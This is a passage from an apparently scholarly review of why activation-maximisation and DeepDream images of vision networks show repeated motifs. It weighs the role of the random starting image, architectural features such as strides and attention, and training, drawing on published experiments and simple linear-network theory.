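MACO fixes the energy at each frequency, and the score of the single filter in the optimality theorem depends only on that energy, so there is nothing left to optimise for that filter. MACO also rules out perfect stripes and any other exactly periodic image, because such images have no energy at most frequencies. Loose repetition is still possible, because phases determine where things are in an image, and eyes scattered at irregular distances can have an ordinary spectrum.

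Fel and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations often contain repeated patterns. They deal with this afterwards by making parts of the image transparent if they had little influence during the run.

MACO's random crops suppress noise, but they may also encourage repeats. Each crop covers about a quarter of the image on average, and MACO enlarges it before scoring it. Most crops would miss a single dog in a corner, so a picture with dogs everywhere would score better overall.

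MACO's images were closer to photographs than those of the 2017 method on all three networks that Fel and colleagues tested, though the gap was often small. They measured this with FID, which compares a network's internal responses to two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For ResNetV2, the FID was 312.66 with MACO and 318.15 with the older method. In a test with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict which of two pictures a network would respond to more, while the older method's images did not help significantly.

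The restraints also reduce activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the added noise from MACO, the average class response rose from 5.05 to 11.7, while FID worsened from 208 to 325. The images that activate the network most strongly are evidently not the most natural-looking, as one would expect if unrestrained ascent exploits patterns that photographs lack.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

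Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, treat repetition as a fault to remove. Their method makes the responses inside the network resemble those produced by real photographs, rather than maximising the target's response. It uses 50 photographs, from the target class or from patches that excite the target neuron.

For each channel in several layers, the program sorts the responses to the new image by size. It does the same for each photograph, then averages the photographs' sorted responses rank by rank and reduces the squared difference between the two lists. Suppose a channel for eyes has 49 positions and a typical photograph of the class strongly excites two of them. A dream that excites twenty has eighteen strong responses too many, and the gradient weakens them. If the photographs also contain many eyes, the repeated eyes can remain.

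The table below gives the results for ResNet50. Accuracy is how often the network assigned the picture to its intended class, and the CLIP column shows how often CLIP did.

| Method | Accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

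DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the responses to real images. Görgün and colleagues found highly repetitive patterns with the Fourier method and MACO, less repetition with DeepInversion, and much cleaner pictures with VITAL. In a study, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures highly about ten times as often as those from the other methods.

These are large differences, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matching. Görgün and colleagues ran the two repetitive methods with random crops, and VITAL and DeepInversion with jitter. If cropping encourages extra copies, part of the improvement comes from not cropping. FID also favours VITAL somewhat, because it compares the kind of statistics that VITAL is designed to match.

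Sorting discards positions, so VITAL can produce the right number of eyes in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report problems with complex spatial arrangements, such as a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image. Maximising a response s(x) minus a penalty λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). In high dimensions, the most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is as repetitive as a sequence can be, although a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

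Their method, EnergyDPS, draws typical images instead. It uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from random pixels in many small steps. At each step the program estimates the finished picture, computes how to strengthen the chosen response, and adds a push in that direction. The aim is to sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where p is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and β sets the strength of the push.

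Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, at similar levels of activation (16.20 on average for EnergyDPS and 16.51 for MACO). EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. Human raters also scored how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea on a scale from 1 to 4, with averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO. There were only four raters, and none of these measures counts repeats. But the results show that strong activation doesn't require an image as unnatural as MACO's.

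### The reply that larger motifs still repeat

Defenders of the other explanations can accept nearly all of this evidence about noise and grids. They reply that priors clean up the fine patterns but leave the larger repeats. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, images made with several hand-designed priors still contain scattered pieces of bell pepper. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* combines the Fourier method with random transformations and still gets clusters of ladybirds and butterflies from MobileNet, a small convolutional network. ResNet50V2 produced more coherent shapes under the same procedure, so the procedure can't be the only cause.

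Repeated patterns also appear when images are optimised without gradients. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by random mutation and kept those that a variant of AlexNet assigned to some class with the highest confidence. In one version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%, though people could not recognise most of the images, and many repeated a single pattern. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, confidence often fell slightly.

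Checkerboard gradients cannot explain that. But the experiment is less decisive than it looks, because networks that compute colour from coordinates tend to draw regular patterns anyway, and the drop in confidence was small. It shows that extra copies raised the scores of many of the images, but not that they were the main reason the scores were high.

The reply seems right that loose constraints allow a second eye to appear but don't cause it. With the neuron objective, pixels outside the neuron's receptive field stay as noise however loose the constraints are. The extra copies must therefore have another cause, such as random crops or an objective that sums over positions.

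Defenders of the artefact view can still point out that total variation, blurring and MACO control only the local or average statistics of an image. VITAL limits the number of strong responses and gets far fewer repeats. Centre-biased regularisation also reduced duplicates, by limiting where the program could draw. A given network therefore need not produce repetition with every method. But a constraint that forces an image to resemble photographs would remove repeats whatever their cause, so its success doesn't show what caused them.

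### The risk that the prior supplies the structure

A strong prior can also hide what the network responds to. If a generator has learned to draw only one-headed dogs, the dogs in its dreams will have one head, even if the network would respond more strongly to three. VITAL has a milder form of this problem. When it produces a dog with two eyes, that number comes from the reference photographs, so the picture isn't evidence that the network would respond less strongly to twenty.

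Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for instance to show that a network relies on a misleading cue. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that are important to how the model works. Text prompts also narrow the search. *DEXTER* (2025) maximises neurons' activations by adjusting the prompt of an image generator, which makes it hard to show a pattern that no prompt describes.

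Zhou and colleagues showed that very different pictures can excite the same feature about equally. They made four pictures while adding a push of varying strength towards a fixed text prompt. The score for matching the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the pictures changed completely, but the feature's response stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The response therefore could not show which parts of a picture came from the network and which came from the prompt.

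## Whether the result depends on the random starting image

An idealised convolutional network cannot turn a uniform grey image into a pattern, however long the program runs, so a dream has to start from an uneven image.

### Why a uniform image stays uniform

Suppose that every layer has a stride of one and that the image wraps around at its edges. Let T shift the image by any number of pixels. The shift moves every response by the same amount and leaves their sum over positions unchanged, so L(Tx) = L(x). The gradient must then shift with the image:

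∇L(Tx) = T∇L(x).

A uniform image looks the same after any shift, so Tx = x and the equation becomes ∇L(x) = T∇L(x). The gradient therefore has the same value at every pixel, or one value per colour in a colour image. The step x + η∇L(x) adds the same amount everywhere, so the image stays uniform. The same argument applies to every later step, so the shade can change but no pattern can appear.

The argument holds even if the network is nonlinear, with rectification, bias terms and stride-one pooling. Jitter, blurring and total variation also treat all positions alike, so adding them doesn't help a pattern form from plain grey. The neuron objective is an exception because it singles out one position, so using it can produce a motif there even from a plain grey start.

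Very little noise is enough to break the symmetry. On the ring of eight pixels, where the period-four wave triples in strength each step, a disturbance of one ten-millionth of full contrast reaches full contrast in about 15 steps. Even rounding errors could therefore start a pattern if they differed from pixel to pixel. Making the noise ten times fainter delays the pattern by about two steps and, in the linear model, changes nothing else.

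### What strides and borders would draw

Strides and borders can also break the symmetry, but the resulting patterns would differ from those that noise produces. With strides, the symmetry argument holds only for shifts by a multiple of their product. The gradient of a grey image must repeat at that interval but can vary within it, as in the checkerboard gradients of strided layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi list a combined stride of 16 for the last convolutional layers of all three networks they studied. If the image edges wrapped around, dreaming on one of those layers from a plain grey image would produce identical tiles 16 pixels wide, and any wider motif would overlap its own copies. Jitter would change what is in the tiles but not their spacing.

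Borders matter because many networks surround the image with zeros, so filters near an edge respond differently from those in the middle. Take a row of nine pixels, all equal to 1, with a zero beyond each end. The filter [1, 0, −1] subtracts each pixel's right neighbour from its left one, so at first only the two end positions respond. After two steps on the sum of squared responses, with η = 0.25, the row is

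1, 2.5, 1, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 1, 2.5, 1.

The stripes start at the ends and spread inward. In a two-dimensional image, they would begin as bands parallel to the edges. If the starting image were a shade of grey that the network represents as zero, it would match the zero padding, and the first layer's input would have no edge at the border. But bias terms usually make that layer's responses nonzero, so the zero padding around the second layer's input then creates an edge.

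Changing the starting noise should move patterns that grow from it, but patterns caused only by strides or borders would appear in the same places in every run.

### Repeated runs from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tested whether the result depended on the starting image. They trained two kinds of three-layer network on handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. For each neuron, they ran gradient ascent from nine random images, rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the neuron's final responses were similar. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron's response could have many separate peaks.

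The result is weak evidence about DeepDream images, however, because these networks were not convolutional. The program maximised one neuron with a separate weight for every pixel, so the pattern could not appear elsewhere in the image. Erhan and colleagues also found that the runs no longer converged to a single image when they moved to patches 20 pixels wide. They attributed this to the greater complexity of larger patches.

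Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the experiment on neurons of a convolutional network, using four random starts for each neuron. The four images for a neuron differed in geometry and style but could share a subject. For one neuron, all four seemed to be variants of a vehicle's wheel.

They used more starting images in their search for images that match a photograph's responses, running it on AlexNet 24 times for each of 24 photographs. Except at the strongest smoothing setting, the standard deviation of the relative error across runs was typically about 0.02 or less, so the runs had found different images that matched the photograph's responses about equally well. For a piece of abstract art, images recovered from deep layers of VGG-VD-16 kept the texture's statistics but differed in the positions of corners, the number and direction of edges, and the colours of patches.

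Even when several starts give the same image, other images may be nearly as good. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with a model of a complex cell in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. If the cell responded equally to stripes in every position, different starts could produce stripes in different positions. Their model cell responded slightly more to some positions than others, as a real cell would. Four of six runs produced the same best image, although stripes in any position gave more than 80% of the maximum response.

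They found something similar in an early layer of VGG-19. When they rewarded a batch of images for differing from one another, the smallest distance between any two images at least doubled, and for some neurons it increased a hundredfold. The average response stayed above 90% of its maximum. So when random starts converge on one image, that image may be only slightly better than many others, and a long run may erase differences that a short run keeps.

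Runs can differ even when they start from the same image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six runs with the same starting noise and settings that produced similar but different images. Small differences in the computer's arithmetic are a possible cause, since the updates can amplify them as they amplify noise.

### Starting from averaged photographs

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the noise with blurred averages of similar photographs. They wanted to see the different kinds of image that excite one neuron, such as the inside and the outside of a cinema for the "movie theater" neuron. For each class, their method had these steps:

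- Record the 4,096 responses of a late layer to each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the class.
- Compress each set of responses to 50 numbers, then to a position on a two-dimensional map where similar photographs lie close together.
- Divide the map into ten clusters.
- Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximisation from that average.

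Starting from an average of 15 photographs worked better than starting from a single photograph or an average of 50, 100 or 200. The finished images had more natural colours and more consistent layouts than images started from noise. Different averages for the "bell pepper" neuron gave red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. Repeated fragments became less common but did not disappear.

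The program kept the general colours and setting of the average image but often did not follow its outlines. For example, a cheeseburger and a milk can came out smaller than their outlines in the averages. The starting image therefore did not fully control the object's size, even when it contained a visible outline.

For some neurons, the generated image hardly depended on the starting image. One neuron in a fully connected hidden layer produced something like a turtle with goggles, whether the program started from an average of human faces or of cars. Images generated for class neurons stayed closer to their starting images, but not always. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the result was a whole pepper. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that whole peppers have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common in the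 training photographs.

Starting from blends of two photographs gives clearer evidence of separate basins. Nguyen and colleagues mixed a photograph of ostrich heads against a blue sky with one of distant ostriches on a grassy plain, in eight proportions. The finished images usually showed one scene or the other, not a mixture. Even the unmixed photographs led to images with more than one ostrich, so the repetition does not require random noise.

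### Starting from a photograph

In a photograph, what is already in each region influences which patterns appear there. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that towers and pagodas tended to fill horizons, that rocks and trees turned into buildings, and that birds and insects appeared among leaves. A horizon already has a long edge for a tower to stand on, whereas in noise any resemblance to part of a scene is faint and can occur anywhere.

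Mahendran and Vedaldi made what they call caricatures by starting from a photograph and strengthening the responses it already produced in the network. With a photograph of a red fox, a late convolutional layer of VGG-M exaggerated the fox's head. The fully connected layers also added several fox heads to the background. The photograph influenced these results through both the starting pixels and the weights in the objective.

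The online tutorial *Feature Visualization II* (not the 2017 article of nearly the same name) optimises images for eight channels in a late layer of Inception v3, first from a photograph of flowers and then from faint noise, keeping each channel's objective fixed. The starting image noticeably changed the results for several channels. But a channel in another layer produced a similar yarn-like texture from noise and from a photograph of a dalmatian.

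When the tutorial maximises whole layers of GoogLeNet, one layer adds animal eyes and fur whatever the starting image. Another layer enhances the bridges and doors in a city-like picture but adds animal faces to a picture of a volcano. The tutorial compares single runs by eye, so these examples illustrate the effect of the starting image but don't measure it.

### What the noise can and cannot decide

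The noise can determine where motifs appear. The optimality theorem for a single filter does not fix the phase of the stripes, and the symmetry argument for a deep channel allows a motif in any position that the strides permit. The noise can also affect which motif appears when several excite the channel almost equally well, as the wheel variants suggest.

The starting image has much less influence over the size of the motifs. It can affect which of several nearly equal spacings dominates, but the filter keeps very different spacings from dominating. With the filter [1, 0, −1] and η = 0.25 on a ring of 224 pixels, stripes 4 pixels apart grow fastest. Stripes 3.93 pixels apart grow almost as fast, and if they started twice as strong, they would still be ahead after a thousand steps. For stripes 8 pixels apart, the chance that Gaussian noise gives them enough of an advantage to be ahead after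 even ten steps is about 1 in 3,300.

The starting noise cannot add a motif to which the network does not respond. For example, a network trained on places does not produce dogs just because the noise sample changes. The available motifs depend on the weights, although preconditioning or a different prior can change which of them a given sample leads to.

All four explanations are compatible with this division, but only in moderate versions. One neuron can produce several kinds of wheel, which would be unexpected if the program always found a single best image, as a strict shared-filter account implies. Starting images as different as faces and cars can both lead to a turtle, which counts against the idea that accidents in the noise determine the motif from scratch. The learned-feature view predicts a stable range of motifs but not where they will appear. The artefact view predicts that grids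 from strides will stay at the same pixels in every run unless jitter moves them.

### A test with many random starts

A direct test would be to dream, say, 20 channels from each of several layers, starting each channel from 100 noise images and keeping the settings the same throughout. Each finished image could then be described by its energy at each spatial frequency and by a Gram matrix of the responses in a fixed layer, since both ignore position. If the network sets the scale and the range of motifs, both measures should vary much more between channels than between starts of the same channel. Separate clusters of Gram matrices within one channel would suggest that the starting noise determined which motif appeared.

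Averaging the 100 finished images for a channel would reveal the effect of strides and borders. With stride one and wrap-around edges, every position is equally likely to contain any part of a motif, so the average should be nearly uniform, with about a tenth of the contrast of a single image. Any grid or bands with more contrast than this would have to come from the strides or the borders. Repeating some runs from identical noise would show how much variation the computer adds.

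Published measurements only partly establish whether the result depends on the random starting image. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) mentions work that generated hundreds of images by activation maximisation and clustered them, but the aim was to study how variations in the algorithm affect the result.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* reports the closest test of activation maximisation, with five random starts for each of seven brain regions. For each region, the type of pattern was the same across starts and only its geometry varied. Curves in the images for V4 were two to three times as large as those for V1, so the size of the pattern depended on the target region rather than the noise. But the model is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye. They also replaced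 one of the 35 images with the clearest face their method had produced.

A feature that appears with every starting image may still not come from the network under study. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) used a face generator as an image prior and found that some features that persisted across many runs, such as the person's gender, could be artefacts of the optimisation.

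## Whether the repetition comes from the architecture or from training

Researchers can separate the effects of architecture and training by giving one architecture different weights, or by training different architectures on the same photographs. Few have done either with dreamed images, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments.

### Copying textures with random weights

Texture synthesis makes a new image with the same texture as a given photograph. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge did this with VGG-19 in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). They ran the photograph through the network and computed a Gram matrix, the table of paired channel responses, for each of several layers. Then they adjusted an image of random pixels until it had nearly the same Gram matrices.

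Gatys and colleagues generated textures that were often almost indistinguishable from the originals when the network had trained weights, but the method failed with random weights. They concluded that learned filters are crucial.

Two later groups succeeded in synthesizing textures with untrained networks. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) used a single convolutional layer with rectification. Some versions had 363 or 3,267 filters, each 11 pixels wide, and another had 1,024 filters in eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels wide. Random filters did as well as or better than filters derived from patches of natural photographs. The version with several sizes often rivalled trained VGG-19 and did particularly well on very regular textures such as brick walls and grids.

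In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) kept the full depth of VGG-19 and gave it small random weights. The textures it produced were also almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the trained network did slightly better on neatly arranged ones. For each layer, they drew several sets of weights and kept the one that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, so the weights were not completely random.

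Both groups suspected that Gatys and colleagues had an optimisation problem. This is plausible because the loss in the original method squares differences between Gram matrices, whose entries are products of two responses. If a layer's responses are ten times weaker, its loss is 10,000 times smaller, and the optimiser may stop before it has changed the image much. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues multiplied their loss by ten million to prevent this, and He and colleagues rescaled each layer's contribution. The failure of Gatys and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that texture synthesis needs trained filters.

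### Why copying a texture is not dreaming

In these experiments the repetition comes from the photograph. A random network that reproduces a brick wall was given a photograph of one to match, whereas a dreaming program has no target image. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found that some deeper random networks reproduced the original photograph exactly.

However, the two procedures are mathematically similar. The diagonal entry G[c, c] of a Gram matrix is the sum of channel c's squared responses, so the DeepDream objective is half the sum of the diagonal. Texture synthesis moves the entries of the matrix towards fixed values, while dreaming maximizes the sum of the diagonal.

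Random filters can do the first job well for a reason that doesn't carry over to the second. A colour patch 11 pixels wide contains 363 numbers. Let S be the 363 by 363 table of how these numbers vary together across the image, and let F hold 363 filters as its rows. Without rectification, the Gram matrix is

G = F S Fᵀ.

If the filters are independent, as random ones almost certainly are, F has an inverse and G determines S completely. Trained filters would give the same information in a different form. Rectification adds information that S lacks, and the good textures probably depend on it.

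Dreaming depends on which patterns the filters respond to most strongly. Two sets of filters can carry the same information about an image but amplify different waves.

### What an untrained network would amplify

By the optimality theorem, the best input for a single random filter is a pattern of stripes. The total response of a layer with many random filters depends much less on the frequency of the stripes, because the DeepDream objective adds up the powers of all the channels at each frequency, and most of the random differences between frequencies average out.

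For a greyscale image and one filter with normally distributed weights, the standard deviation of the power is about as large as its average. With 64 filters, the standard deviation of the total is only about an eighth of the average. If the step size makes a wave of average power grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, a wave whose power is one standard deviation higher outgrows it by a factor of 18 over ten steps with one filter, but by a factor of only 1.5 with 64. A short dream on an untrained first layer should therefore still look much like noise, although a long enough one should produce stripes.

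Training makes the first layer's response depend more on spatial frequency. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the combined response of all the filters in the first layer to different spatial frequencies. Before training, the response was roughly equal at every frequency. Afterwards, it was strongest at intermediate frequencies and weak at very low and very high ones. When they trained a version of VGG from different random weights, the resulting frequency profiles had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with one another on three sets of photographs. The correlation between the trained and untrained profiles was close to zero.

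When Chowers and Weiss trained networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, the first layer's profile still had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the usual one. A first layer can therefore acquire its preferred range of stripe widths from photographs without learning to recognise anything in them.

It is harder to predict what deeper untrained layers would produce. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* comes close to testing this. It reports that some units in an untrained network respond selectively to faces, and that such units appear across a wide range of random weight sizes. The researchers also constructed the images that these units prefer, using two methods other than gradient ascent on pixels. In one, they showed the network 2,500 pictures of light and dark blobs and added the pictures together, weighting each by the unit's response to it. In the other, they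 used a generator.

A sum of blobs is a rough linear estimate of what a unit prefers, and a generator adds its own structure, so neither method shows whether plain gradient ascent would cover the image with copies. The face-selective units are evidence against one prediction of the learned-feature view, that nothing in an untrained network should favour faces. But a unit that responds more to faces than to other photographs can still respond most to something that looks nothing like a face.

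### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can give the same architecture different weights. For each training photograph, a program finds a faint change that worsens the network's answer, and the network then trains on the altered photograph. Fel and colleagues note that fine noise is rarer in networks trained this way, so the noise must depend at least partly on the weights.

There is less reason to expect adversarial training to reduce the number of repeated objects. It discourages the network from reacting strongly to faint changes in an image, but drawing a second dog takes large changes to the pixels.

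The few available pictures fit this argument. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) made class images from noise with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In an image for "Border terrier", most of the recognisable content scattered towards the edges unless the program started with a small patch in the middle and gradually enlarged it. They attributed the scattering to the network's shift invariance. Images for "ATM" were noisy with a weak total-variation penalty and blurry with a strong one, unless the program also randomly altered the colours during optimisation.

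These pictures show that an adversarially trained network can still produce scattered parts. But they are single examples chosen to illustrate the group's own techniques, so they can't show how much adversarial training changes the number of copies.

### Convolutional and fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. The network would train just as well if the pixels of all the training photographs were rearranged in the same random way. The architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it has no built-in preference for stripes. A convolutional network would do much worse on the rearranged photographs because its filters combine neighbouring pixels.

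Tsuzuku and Sato compared a fully connected network, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, with four convolutional networks. They trained the networks on several sets of small images. Then they added a faint wave to the images, one spatial frequency at a time, and measured how many of the networks' answers changed.

Most of the convolutional networks were very sensitive to certain groups of neighbouring frequencies. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the most effective wave changed 72.3% to 95.8% of the answers, depending on the network. Random noise within the same limit changed 13.0% to 26.4%. In most cases, the fully connected network had no such sensitive frequencies.

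The sensitivity also depended on what the networks had learned. The most effective frequencies differed between sets of images, even for the same architecture. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a single wave changed 90.8% of one convolutional network's answers and none of another's. Convolution evidently makes a network likely to be sensitive to waves, but it does not guarantee this or determine the frequency.

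The sensitive frequencies come in groups because the filters are small. A filter three pixels wide can't distinguish waves of nearly equal frequency. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained such filters to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, the filters also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency.

This comparison is the best evidence that convolution itself favours waves, but it has two weaknesses. The fully connected network was much shallower than most of the others, so the networks differed in more than weight sharing. The test also measured whether the networks' answers changed, not whether their responses grew stronger.

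### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between all the patches, and then a small network processes each patch separately. If vision transformers also produce repeated motifs, convolutional layers aren't necessary for repetition.

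Transformers still share weights, because every patch goes through the same conversion and the same small networks. The conversion is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its filter width. But attention can connect distant patches from the first layer, so a transformer doesn't have a limited receptive field. It also adds information about each patch's position, which breaks exact translation equivariance. Comparing a transformer with a convolutional network is therefore a better test of limited receptive fields than of shared weights.

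Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, started from noise and maximised

L(x) = Σ f[p],

where f[p] is the response of one feature at patch p. This has the same form as the channel objective, so it can also reward extra copies. Attention allows one copy to affect the response to another, so the gain may be smaller or larger than simple counting suggests.

The transformer's features progressed with depth from textures to parts to whole objects, much as they do in convolutional networks. They also tended to stay local, except in the last layer, where the response was nearly uniform across the image. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, one middle-layer feature responded to almost all the gravel and not to the lizard, although attention could have spread the response across the whole image. The network apparently learned during training the locality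 that convolutional networks have by design.

The clearest report of repetition comes from Görgün and colleagues, who used the Fourier method and MACO and got highly repetitive patterns from both ResNet50 and ViT-L-32, a transformer with patches 32 pixels wide. Even if random crops encouraged some of the repetition, the ViT-L-32 result is good evidence that repeated motifs do not require a stack of convolutional layers.

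*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* reports a larger difference between architectures. In the middle layers of MobileNet, many channels produced honeycombs, grids and checkerboards. The first two layers of the transformer ViT-B/16 also produced regular dots, lines and stripes, like woven fabric. But the transformer's class images were diffuse and had no clear boundaries, unlike MobileNet's, which showed clusters of insects.

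The researchers attribute ViT-B/16's diffuse images to attention, but the networks differ in size and training as well as architecture. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, compared with about 25.6 million for ResNet50V2, the convolutional network with the more coherent shapes, and about 4.2 million for MobileNet. The researchers also judged the images by eye.

Periodic images from early transformer layers don't show that the underlying features need periodic input. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) separates a transformer's responses into many features and looks for the photographs that excite each one. Early-layer features often responded to only a few patches of a photograph, sometimes just one. An objective that sums over patches could still fill a whole image with the pattern that excites such a feature.

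In at least one case, however, the network seems to detect the repetition itself. Ghiasi and colleagues examined transformers trained on captions with CLIP. One feature's dreamed image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated it most strongly contained many copies of various objects. The feature therefore seems to respond to many similar things, whatever they are. Captions often mention crowds and rows, so such a feature is useful for a network trained on them.

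Patch structure is visible under some conditions. Besides dreaming from noise, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* made faint changes to photographs to raise the score of a wrong class. The changes for ViT-B/16 formed a grid or checkerboard that was absent or much weaker for ResNet50V2. The likely cause is the stride of the patch conversion, since the gradient can follow a similar pattern within every patch. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the program could change each pixel five times as much for ViT-B/16.

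Jitter can hide this grid in dreams. Ghiasi and colleagues shifted the image by up to 32 pixels along each axis, enough to place a 16-pixel patch boundary at any pixel. The patches may therefore have affected a dream even if it shows no visible patch edges.

Convolutional architectures can also produce grids. When Gatys and colleagues replaced VGG-19 with a close variant of AlexNet, an artificial grid covered their synthesised textures. They suspected that the AlexNet variant's larger receptive fields and strides caused it. Both networks had been trained on ImageNet, so the architecture explains the grid better than the training images do.

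### Ostrich heads and fully connected layers

The extra ostrich heads that Nguyen and colleagues found in CaffeNet, their variant of AlexNet, are harder to attribute to shared filters because the network's last layers are fully connected. The first of these layers receives a 6 by 6 grid of responses from each of 256 channels and has a separate weight for each of the 9,216 responses.

A simplified class score shows how training can have a similar effect to sharing. Let h[p] be the response of a head detector at position p, and let the score be

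s = Σ w[p] · h[p],

with a separate learned weight w[p] for each position. If the training photographs show ostrich heads in many places, training makes w[p] positive in many places. Each additional head then raises the score, although no rule ties the weights together. If heads appeared only in the centre during training, the weights near the edges would have no reason to become positive.

The convolutional layers still contribute to the repetition by applying the same head detector at all 36 positions. Training determines how much the detector's response at each position contributes to the class score. CaffeNet has two hidden layers between the detectors and the class score, so the contributions do not simply add up, and some extra heads may have no effect. But the network can still repeat parts despite the unshared weights in these later layers, as long as it learns from the photographs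 to recognize an object in many places.

There is some evidence that training produces this tolerance. Starting from noise, Kun He and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs from the responses in different layers of VGG-19. With random weights, they recovered accurate pictures from every convolutional layer and rough outlines from the first two fully connected layers. With trained weights, they could rarely recover even outlines from the last pooling layer.

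The same architecture can therefore preserve much more about where things are than the trained network seems to. This fits the idea that training makes deep responses less dependent on the exact arrangement of an object's parts. The evidence isn't conclusive because reconstruction can also fail when the optimiser gets stuck. The trained network's reconstruction did not improve when He and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 iterations, but more steps don't always free a stuck optimiser.

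### How training selects frequencies

A theory of linear networks explains how architecture and training could jointly produce a preference for certain stripes. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) studies a network with one convolutional filter as large as the image, followed by a fully connected layer. The image wraps around at its edges, and the network has no rectification.

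They follow the strength of each wave in the filter during training. Suppose that the network is learning one distinction between classes. Let K be the strength of a wave in the filter and D its strength in the pattern that separates the classes. For small random starting weights, the wave grows approximately as

d(K²)/dt ∝ K² · D · (s − a),

where s is the strength of the distinction in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned so far. At first a is close to zero, so K² grows exponentially at a rate proportional to D. If one wave is twice as strong in the data as another, its K² grows 10,000-fold while the other's grows 100-fold. Once the stronger wave has brought a up to s, both stop growing. The filter ends up with only the dominant frequencies of the differences between classes.

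During training, the photographs determine which waves grow in the filter, much as the filter determines which waves grow in the image during dreaming. A frequency that was prominent in the photographs can therefore reappear as stripes in the dream.

In a fully connected linear network, by contrast, each neuron's weights become a mixture of the complete patterns that distinguish the classes. Among inputs of a fixed norm, the one that activates a linear neuron most has the same pattern as its weights, so dreaming would produce that mixture once. Both networks could be trained on the same images with the same gradient descent, so the difference comes from the convolution, which reduces the patterns to a few waves.

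Pinson and colleagues confirmed the frequency bias in linear networks trained on simple shapes and on four classes of small photographs. They also trained deeper networks with rectification, but only to test the order in which the networks learned the distinctions. The theory also allows filters as large as the image, which can isolate a single frequency far better than VGG-19's three-pixel filters can.

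The first-layer measurements complicate the picture. Chowers and Weiss derived a formula for the sensitivity of a linear network's filters to a component of the training patches, which for photographs is roughly a spatial frequency. After t training steps, it is approximately proportional to

(1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ,

where λ² is the component's average energy in the patches and η is the learning rate. Low frequencies have a large λ in photographs. The top of the fraction soon reaches 1, and dividing by λ keeps the sensitivity low. High frequencies have a small λ, and training has hardly begun to affect them. The sensitivity is highest in between, and the formula fits trained ResNet and VGG networks very well.

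The frequencies that a first layer amplifies most are not necessarily those with the most energy in photographs. Pinson and colleagues analyze frequencies that distinguish classes, while Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels are unrelated to individual patches. In both theories, the statistics of the training images and the progress of gradient descent determine which frequencies the layer amplifies, and convolution makes it amplify them everywhere in the image.

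### What each factor fixes and the missing experiment

Architecture mainly determines where a motif can excite a channel. Because filters are shared across positions, the same motif can excite a channel in many places. Strides and patches set the spacing of grids, and receptive fields limit the motif's size. Training determines most of what the motif looks like, including whether it resembles animals or buildings and what width of simple stripes excites a channel most.

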